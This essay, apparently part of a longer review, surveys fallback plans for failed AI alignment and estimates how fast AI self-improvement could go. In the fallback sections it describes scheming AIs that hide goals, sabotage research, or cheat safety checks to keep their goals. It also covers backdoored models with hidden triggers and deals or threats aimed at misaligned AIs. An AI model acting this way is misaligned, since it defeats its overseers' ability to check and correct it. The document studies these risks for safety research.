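The plans described so far aim for a good future, or at least for enough time to reach one. A smaller group of writers asks what to do if a good future is probably out of reach. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) lists what has to go right for a superintelligence to bring about utopia. The right people must build it, know which values they want and how to put them into a machine, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. He thinks avoiding a set of terrible outcomes is easier than reaching one particular good one.

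Avoiding the worst outcomes matters most if some failures are much worse than others. People usually have extinction in mind, but Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

### Near misses

An AI that cares only about paperclips might kill everyone for their atoms, but it gains nothing from suffering as such. An AI built around human values keeps track of people and of what is good or bad for them, so a mistake in its design can do more harm. In one of Gloor's examples, the makers describe human-like creatures and the conditions meant to make them happy. But they get the conditions wrong, so the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures.

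Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* makes the argument with a function V that scores outcomes exactly as people would. An AI that maximises V is almost the same program as one that maximises −V, so a single sign error could turn the best possible AI into the worst. Even without an error, somebody who wanted something from the AI could try to extort it by threatening to bring about whatever V ranks lowest.

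Dai pictured an attempt at Friendly AI as landing somewhere in a circle around its target. If the AIs that cause fates worse than extinction also lie close to that target, a careful project may be more likely than a careless one to build one of them. He thought the danger was greater when an AI extracts values from people automatically than when programmers write its values by hand. That difference is not obvious, since a handwritten description could easily produce Gloor's miserable creatures.

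For illustration, score a good future 1, extinction 0 and a near miss −k. An ambitious plan has a 20% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a near miss. A cautious plan has a 15% chance of a good future and no chance of a near miss. Everything else ends in extinction. The ambitious plan is better only if

0.20 − 0.01 × k > 0.15,

which means that k must be below 5. If the chance of a near miss were 0.1%, the limit would be 50. Nobody knows how to estimate these numbers well. Dai said people could only use their intuition here, and he thought it extremely unreliable.

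Arbital considers protecting the AI with a decoy. Its makers would design it to treat someone writing a certain meaningless string on paper as the worst possible event. If the sign of its goal flipped, the AI would cover the universe with harmless paper, and a blackmailer would threaten only to write the string. But an AI that can edit its own goals would notice that people have a reason to write the string only because its goal forbids it. It could remove that reason by deleting the rule, which would also remove the decoy.

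Arbital's preferred solution is to keep information about which outcomes people would find worst out of early AIs. A limited AI that avoids every side effect its operators have not approved does not need to be told which side effects would be worst. If people train it on examples, they can label death and everything worse than death the same way, as "bad". The same concern counts against using CEV, or most other indirectly defined goals, in a first superintelligence, because an AI that can work out everything people value can also work out what they most dread.

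One reader asked how an AI could learn that people value being free of pain without learning about pain. Another pointed out that an AI with a single "bad" label would treat extinction and anything worse as equally bad. This seems tolerable if the AI rarely has to choose between them. The first problem is harder, though the AI might be safe enough if it were ignorant only of extreme pain.

### Settling for pleasure

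In Dai's 2011 thread, one reader wanted to give up on capturing all of human values and have the AI maximise one simple thing people care about, sacrificing the rest. If people were unhappy with the result, the AI could modify them until they were happy with it. The reader had in mind "orgasmium", LessWrong's word for matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He thought this much worse than a full human future, but better than extinction and considerably easier to program than CEV.

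Dai had written about the same idea as a plan for a different case, in which moral philosophy turns out to be easy. People would then know how much worse a universe of pleasure is than the best possible future, and how much better it is than extinction. He expected trouble finding enough programmers willing to kill everyone to create such a universe unless it was really clear that doing so was right. This is a serious practical objection, because a plan that has to be ready quickly needs people to build it.

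The goal is also more complicated than it sounds. The AI has to identify correctly which arrangements of matter can feel. If it gets this wrong, it may fill the universe with programs that feel nothing, which would amount to extinction. If it scores outcomes by pleasure minus pain, a sign error would make it maximise pain. Its makers could leave pain out of the score, but then the AI would have no reason to avoid causing it. Gloor warns that even an AI that counts pain may cause a great deal of it if preventing it would slow the production of happiness.

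Another reader preferred an AI that would eliminate everything capable of experience, including itself once it had finished. A third suggested "kill no humans" as a minimum, then wondered whether an AI could kill everyone, freeze the bodies and revive somebody later.

### Goals to fall back on

Gloor's "fail-safe" measures leave the ambitious goal in place and prepare for it to go wrong. In one of them, the AI's makers give it two goals:

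goal = U₁ if U₁ passes certain safety checks, and U₂ if it does not.

U₁ might be a full account of human values. U₂ is simpler and less ambitious, so it is less likely to lead to something terrible. Caspar Oesterheld, who contributed ideas to Gloor's paper, calls this second goal a backup utility function.

The plan depends on detecting the fault. Gloor says that people with different values would have to agree on the checks, and that the backup must take over in the right circumstances, but he does not design a check. One possible check is to have U₁ score worlds that everybody can rank, such as an ordinary day on Earth and the same day with everyone in agony. That would expose a reversed sign immediately, but a mistake about what makes some unfamiliar creature happy would show up only if somebody included that creature.

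The checks also have to run before the AI becomes powerful, or in a part of the system it cannot alter, because an AI already pursuing U₁ would have a reason to cheat on them to keep that goal. This is the problem of corrigibility again.

Even an unreliable check could help a lot. In the example above, suppose it catches 80% of near misses but also rejects 5% of good goals, and that the backup goal is no better than extinction. The ambitious plan's chance of success falls from 20% to 19%, while its chance of a near miss falls from 1% to 0.2%. The ambitious plan now beats the cautious one whenever k is below 20, up from 5. Adding the check is worthwhile for anyone who puts k above 1.25.

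A related design needs no fault detector. The AI's first goal is to be shut down, and its second is to do useful work. A weak AI cannot shut itself down, so it does the work. An AI strong enough to escape control could use the same abilities to switch itself off. But the AI might misbehave to frighten people into shutting it down sooner, and the design offers no protection against AIs that other people build.

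Careless developers are unlikely to install a backup, so Gloor suggests they test early systems with a "dummy goal". It should be easy to program, interesting enough to show whether the AI is becoming more intelligent, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly takes off. He gives no example. Companies that train models on work their customers pay for have little reason to adopt a dummy goal.

Some experiments suggest that developers can change how a misaligned model misbehaves without making it aligned. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes training GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Stastny then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lower case, without using the trigger. In some versions the trigger stopped working, but in others the model meowed in lower case. With open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues used a similar method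 to make triggered answers to harmful requests much less useful. Ordinary safety training hardly changed those answers.

Stastny argues that training might change a scheming AI's goal more easily than it stops the scheming, because the AI may behave well in training to protect almost any long-term goal. This would explain why someone could influence a misaligned model without being able to align it. The argument is plausible, but he had put the faults in his models himself. He also found that language models react strongly to training on any unlikely text, which may account for part of the effect.

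It is not clear which faults to prefer in an AI. Stastny would at least like to avoid spite and sadism. A modest goal can be worse than a greedy one. In Gloor's comparison, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to use few resources for anything else, while one that only wants to protect a single paperclip has galaxies to spare for robot workers, or for simulations of evolution that might contain suffering minds.

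### Threats and appeals to self-interest

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to influence an AI that somebody else had built. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 whose goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. In this scenario, Nelson publicly promised years earlier that if people built a friendly AI instead, he would have it simulate the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations as a real one. He would shut the simulation down if the simulated AI tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish its calculation if it spared humanity. A real rogue AI that reads the promise cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

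Let s be the probability that the AI gives to being in a simulation. It does better by sparing people if

chance of finishing if it spares them > (1 − s) × chance of finishing if it is real and takes the Earth.

If those chances are 98% and 99.9%, s only has to be about 2%, so the threat can work on an AI that gains little from taking the Earth. It would not work on an AI that wants unlimited paperclips and does not count simulated paperclips as real. It could work on an AI that wants to finish a calculation, because finishing it inside a simulation counts just as much as finishing it outside.

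The threat could fail in several ways. Nelson himself pointed out that the AI might destroy the world before it considered the idea. Critics added that it might notice flaws in the simulation. Before it looked at the outside world, it might also rewrite itself so that it could not understand such threats, and anyone who simulated it later would find that it ignored the threats. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible.

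Nelson's promise is hard to believe because the people who would have to keep it are already safe, and nothing they do to a simulated AI can help them. He wanted the promise to use less than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and to excuse them from anything they found blatantly unethical. A later supporter of a similar promise still worried that, a million years after the danger had passed, he would no longer feel strongly enough to give up ten planets for it. The more an AI doubts the promise, the smaller s becomes. An AI that gives in to Nelson's threat might also give in to threats from others, including blackmailers.

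Alexey Turchin's *Plan B in AI Safety approach* relies more on the AI's self-interest. Turchin assumes that alignment will not be ready in time, so besides limiting AI's power, he wants to persuade future AIs that people are worth more to them alive than as atoms. He argues that a young AI needs people to run the electricity supply and other infrastructure, while a mature AI has nothing to fear from people and might someday meet aliens who would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers.

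This argument doesn't depend on a promise, because the AI can judge for itself whether people are useful, but its judgment may change. One critic replied that once the AI has robots that copy themselves, it will run short of atoms and energy, and the robots will do every job better than people. If so, the electricity argument gives the AI a reason to spare people only until robots can run the power stations. That leaves the hope about aliens, which is close to Bostrom's Hail Mary.

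### Paying an AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) describes deals that developers could make with misaligned AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI will soon be obsolete, and its successor may have different goals, so a deal may be its best option. The AI would show that it was misaligned, report security holes and stop sabotaging research. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

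The price depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it will refuse anything less than half the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, with a utility function close to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

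where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. No fortune can bring u above 1. If the AI gives a 51% chance to people paying what they promise, it will prefer a payment of x dollars to rebellion when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

Any payment x above about $393 is enough, which Forethought converts to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI thought people were 60% likely to pay, rather than 51%, $180 would be enough. But if it thought rebellion had a 60% chance of success and people were still only 51% likely to pay, no sum would be enough. The method therefore fails against an AI that is sure of winning, and it works best with AIs that trust people to pay.

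That trust is hard to earn. AIs are not legal persons, so they can't sue over a broken promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are very poorly placed to know what is true, because people have so much control over them. An offer may be another safety test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a proposal that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs that they have deceived in tests. Small, immediate payments would also help, because developers can build a record of making them. AIs are therefore much more likely to believe the promise of 10 cents a day than Nelson's promise.

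People also have to trust the AI, because nobody can immediately verify a promise not to take over. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that this side of the problem has had too little attention, and recommends buying things that people can check soon, such as evidence of past sabotage. It also doubts that a company has the authority to promise an AI part of humanity's future. If AI improves very quickly, there may be hardly any time when models are strong enough to be worth trading with but not so strong that they would refuse.

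In an experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to a task instead of lying about it. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. So the model responded to being heard, but the experiment gives little evidence that money can buy cooperation. Paying an AI for evidence of scheming might even backfire if it learned that it could scheme, keep the proof and sell it later.

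### Planning for failure

One of Dai's readers insisted that the only way to solve the problem was to solve it, and planning for failure can look like giving up. Gloor answers that some people should work on avoiding the worst outcome while others continue to aim for the best. That is a good answer for a backup goal or a deal, which people can add to an attempt at alignment, but it doesn't justify building the pleasure-maximising AI, which would end every other attempt. A developer with a fallback might also feel safe enough to launch sooner.

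Moral views determine k, and disagreement about them is harder to settle. Knutsson and Vinding are mainly concerned with severe suffering, such as that of torture victims or someone whose whole family has just been murdered. A person with this view might put k in the thousands, while someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of happy lives might put it near 1. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* questions even the good future's score of 1, arguing that an AI aligned with today's values could lock in today's neglect of suffering.

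Gloor believes that virtually every value system can accept fail-safe measures. This is probably true of measures that require almost no sacrifice, such as a test for a reversed sign. But people will disagree about whether to lower the chance of success by five percentage points to remove a 1% chance of a near miss.

A fallback also has to do what its makers intend. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI that would end the human race as soon as possible because it had the apparently modest goal of minimising human suffering. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that better wording would not be enough, because errors in training make a model deviate from its objective however well people specify it. If so, the best fallbacks still work when training only roughly succeeds. Forethought claims that risk aversion has this advantage, since an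 AI needs only a general tendency to prefer a likely small payment to a less likely victory. Forethought suggests that developers start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are.

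## How fast self-improvement would go

Which plans are useful depends on how quickly AI improves once it does most of its own research. Developers could start measuring a model's risk aversion this month, while the children in Dai's plan would need about twenty-five years to grow up. If the improvement takes ten years, people can study each system before the next one arrives, negotiate treaties and correct mistakes, but if it takes a few months, they will have to rely on what they have already prepared.

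### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to go from below human level to far above it, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that an AI redesigning itself improves the mind that does the designing, whereas people who invent better tools still think with the same brains. Hanson thought intelligence was made up of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which developers would build up gradually and copy or buy from one another. He could imagine the world economy doubling every few weeks, but he expected it to speed up as a whole, without any single project getting far ahead.

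The leading AI developers are still only months apart, much as Hanson expected. But neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which largely determines whether self-improvement speeds up or slows to a stop.

### The returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built a simple model around this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in 2025. In the model, AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so progress can come only from software, meaning better algorithms and training data. Software capability is roughly how much useful AI work the same chips can do.

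Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. One doubling of capability then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive as they were, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

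times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 148 months | 29 months |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | 6 months |
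| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 38 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 20 months | 8 days |

With r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. No real process does that, because there must be a limit to how good software can get on a given set of chips. But over the first ten doublings, software would improve eightfold in the first 13 months and then a further 128-fold in the next seven months.

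The value of r also matters to the old dispute over whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. If r is 2, a developer three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.4 times as good in the third month and about nine times as good in the nineteenth. A high r therefore favours Yudkowsky's view that one project would pull ahead, unless the others can copy its ideas. If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks over time.

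To estimate r, researchers compare past gains in software with the effort that went into them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same figure for better algorithms as Scher and colleagues, a threefold gain each year, or 1.6 doublings. This makes r 1.6 if total research effort doubled once a year over the same period, or 0.8 if it doubled twice a year. The paper also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the first stage of training were worth another factor of 3, which would double either value of r. Outsiders know little about how much effort developers have put in, so it is hard to tell whether r is above or below 1.

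Estimates from other kinds of software do not settle whether r is above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, puts r somewhat below 1 for a chess program and higher in some other fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1.

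Their model also includes how much AI speeds up research at the start, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. This is slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, but still too fast for a plan that needs ten years.

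### Chips and slow experiments

AI researchers need chips for their experiments, so a thousand researchers sharing the same chips may not achieve much more than a hundred. The simple model leaves this out and assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.

If doubling the researchers without adding chips multiplies their output by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1, then each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r × a is above 1. With a = 0.5 and r = 2, every doubling takes six months, so ten take five years instead of 20 months. If r is 1.2 instead, they take more than 17 years. A fairly ordinary shortage of chips could therefore turn an explosion into steady progress or a slowdown.

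A shortage of chips might not slow self-improvement much, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and cleverer researchers may need fewer experiments. Efficiency gains will relieve the shortage if ideas that work on small models usually work on large ones, but they will not help much if the only informative experiments are as big as the latest training run. Anthropic's automated alignment research gives a small reason for caution, since a method that did very well on small models gave no clear gain in the company's production system.

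Training time is another limit. A better model cannot help with research until its training is finished. If training takes two months, a developer cannot have a new model every eight days, though one training run might bring several doublings at once.

In reality the number of chips also grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. This growth makes actual progress faster than the model suggests. It also makes r harder to estimate, because nearly all the evidence comes from years in which developers were adding both researchers and chips.

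### Longer tasks

METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If this growth continues, the horizon will reach a month of human work (about 170 hours) in about ten months and a year of work in just under two years.

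This pace may not continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found a similar pace early in 2026, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. The measurements are also rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a margin of error for one model that runs from 5 to 66 hours.

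A more serious problem is that METR's original tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score all the tasks, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, and warned that the speedup may not extend to other work.

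In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such curves with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in internal use than the curves suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first finding. Its agents succeed a little less than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But AI research includes plenty of work that computers can score, such as making a training program run faster, so an AI that is good only at such work could still speed up the research a great deal.

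### What AI contributes at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. People also have to review the code, which has become a new bottleneck.

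Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring research ability. In the first, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so real training should not be expected to speed up 52 times.

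In a harder version of this job, volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started six AI models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. So AI was extremely good at improving a program that nobody had optimised, but much less so after people had already found most of the improvements. r is supposed to capture this kind of diminishing return, though stronger models have appeared since the test.

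The second test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April.

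These were moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 others where the person's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If q is the share of moments when people choose badly, a model wins

0.64q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

of the time overall, which is more than half only if q is above 68%. Researchers surely do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, but Mythos Preview was not ready to direct the research by itself.

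In a March poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work at four times the speed. One guess in the LessWrong discussion of that post is about 1.55 times the speed. People who write code ten times as fast still have to hold meetings, wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

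METR's autumn study looked at Anthropic's progress as a whole, which is much closer to the input required for the model. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that during eleven weeks at the company, METR saw scores for three unreleased models that were better than any public one. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate that progress had doubled in speed is less certain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

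METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times during the study. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

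TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But better tools make researchers more productive, so progress can double in speed once even if r, the returns to research effort, is low. The extra speed would then fade as ideas became harder to find. METR's study is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weak evidence that the speed will keep rising.

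### What AI contributes at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

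OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If losing 40% of the people does the same damage as losing 30% of the chips, then in the earlier notation

0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 0.41. For progress to speed up with a fixed number of chips, r would then have to be above 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4, twice Davidson and Houlden's middle value. The same numbers imply that agents make research about 23% faster. This puts a great deal of weight on two hypothetical questions, and a could change as agents improve. But it suggests that the people doing the research value chips more than colleagues, which is what one would expect if experiments are the bottleneck.

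OpenAI's benchmark scores also show a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts OpenAI's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the period since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates the change. The report also says that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. One researcher thought he was better than AI at choosing ideas but was not at all confident that this would last.

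Some critics never accepted that any of this pointed to an explosion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says AI-written code suggests that the technology is helpful, but not "a great leap". The computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses big companies of jumping on a "hype train", and the article notes that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public days before its warning. Giansiracusa is right about the code, but both critics were responding to what Anthropic published in June. METR's study has since made it much harder to argue that AI has had little effect on the pace of research.

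### How much warning each plan needs

Nobody has carried out any of these plans, so the times here are rough estimates. Embryo selection would take longer than the time available in any row of the table. Nobody can give a date for uploading, but it would probably take too long as well, unless AI speeds it up.

A treaty probably needs several years of preparation. Anthropic points out that inspection systems for other dangerous technologies took decades to build. But once inspectors know where the chips are, governments could order a halt in days, so the halt can come fairly late as long as the preparation comes before the rise in AI capabilities.

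Developers might adapt a guardrail from an existing model in months, but a complete Scientist AI is likely to take years. An indirectly defined goal also needs years of mathematics first, but very little time after that. The makers of a limited AI that stops the others need a lead. Three months might be enough if r is high, because the lead would then grow.

Having AI do the alignment research depends most on what happens during the rise. It needs perhaps one to four years in which models are good enough to help but not yet able to take over. With r = 0.8, there would probably be that much time. With r = 2, most of the improvement comes in the last seven months, and researchers would have only weeks to check each generation. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would matter much more at that point than it does now, because the whole tenth doubling would take less than 14 days.

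Fallback goals and deals with AIs need the least warning, perhaps a few months, if developers install or test them before training the model that might need them.

All of this assumes people use the time well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They note that American drug regulators must give 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, and that the meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. AI advisers might help people decide more quickly, but if a legislature needs a year to pass a law, several doublings would still happen before it finished.

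### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be r measured inside a frontier developer. Measuring it requires a record of how much research people and agents did each quarter, how many chips their experiments used, and how much more efficient the software became. METR has seen such data at Anthropic, so developers can evidently collect it.

A developer could estimate a by randomly giving some teams more agents and others more chips, then comparing their results after a few months. This would give a far better estimate than asking researchers what they would trade. Anthropic could repeat its judgement test on randomly chosen moments, then carry out both the model's suggestion and the person's. METR could also keep testing new models on the training contest, starting from the latest record, where the easy improvements are gone. If AI began to find improvements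 there more cheaply than people do, and kept finding them as the record fell, that would be a strong sign of a high r.

It would be hard to measure r in time. After a first doubling of six months, the second takes 6 months if r is 1, 5.3 if r is 1.2 and 4.2 if r is 2. METR had far better access than any other outsider, but its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration still ranged from 1.3 to 3. With measurements that rough, people might not be able to tell these cases apart until after a third or fourth doubling. If r is 2, the fourth doubling ends after 15 of the 20 months.

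## Whether all developers can be held back

Measuring the speed of self-improvement helps only if somebody can respond to a bad result. If governments can hold back every developer, they can order a delay, and almost every other plan benefits from the extra time. If they can't, a developer that stops loses its lead to a less careful one, so a backup plan has to work during a race, in the few months that separate the leading developers.

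In an essay written after his two on automated alignment research, Carlsmith argues that holding all developers back is feasible but hard. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, but he doubts it could stay confident for decades. Developers need both chips and ideas, and inspectors can find chips much more easily than ideas.

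### What inspectors can find

Advanced chips come from very few places. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. A large training run would also be hard to hide from a power company. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, and about 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take only about 320 chips, which fit in one large room. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would leave 16 chips unmonitored, and those would take about five years to finish the smaller run.

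Anthropic wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data centre that serves chatbots to customers can also train a new model, so inspectors might know about every data centre in a country without knowing what the chips inside are doing. Developers also have a strong incentive to cheat, because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead.

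Features built into chips would help hold developers back. A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Chips could also be built to connect only to approved chips, which would stop people from combining them into a large cluster without approval, and to produce a signed record of each training run for inspectors to check.

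Older chips lack these reporting features, but they matter less each year. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the world's AI computing capacity has more than quadrupled each year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip had the features, the older chips would provide about a sixteenth of total capacity after two years. A government that controlled the building housing the new chips could still try to tamper with them.

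None of this reveals a new algorithm, which somebody can develop in secret and email to others. MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements behind two leading language models and estimated how much computing power it took to develop each one. About half could have been developed with eight H100s, fewer than the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. This supports Scher and colleagues' view that limits on chips are not enough without limits on research.

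Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce such limits at home, since governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons. The difficulty is being sure that a rival country is enforcing them too. He finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself, and much more frightening than the surveillance of chips.

### How much computing power is dangerous

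Many proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain size, often 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some models that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

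The news is worse for some plans than for others. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is low enough to cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power in Anthropic's proposed threshold. The AI Futures Project's Plan A looks more vulnerable, because it publishes all algorithms and relies on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raises the concern that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers most models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have taken several times 10²⁶. He says what matters is how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. Nobody knows that yet, but if the figure is lower than Plan A assumes, the plan's slowdown can't last as long.

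Whatever the figure is, it falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a country stops at today's frontier while a secret project with a fraction of its computing power continues. The project catches up after

t = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g),

where f is the fraction and g is how many times less computing power the same capability needs each year. The usual estimate of g is about 3, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025, and gets a range from 16 to 60.

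| Yearly gain, g | Time to catch up with 10% of the computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic about a halt. Developers often improve small models by training them on the answers of larger ones, and a halt would stop the supply of better models to learn from. There would also be fewer researchers running experiments, and they would have fewer chips. But AI that automates research could make g larger than it has ever been.

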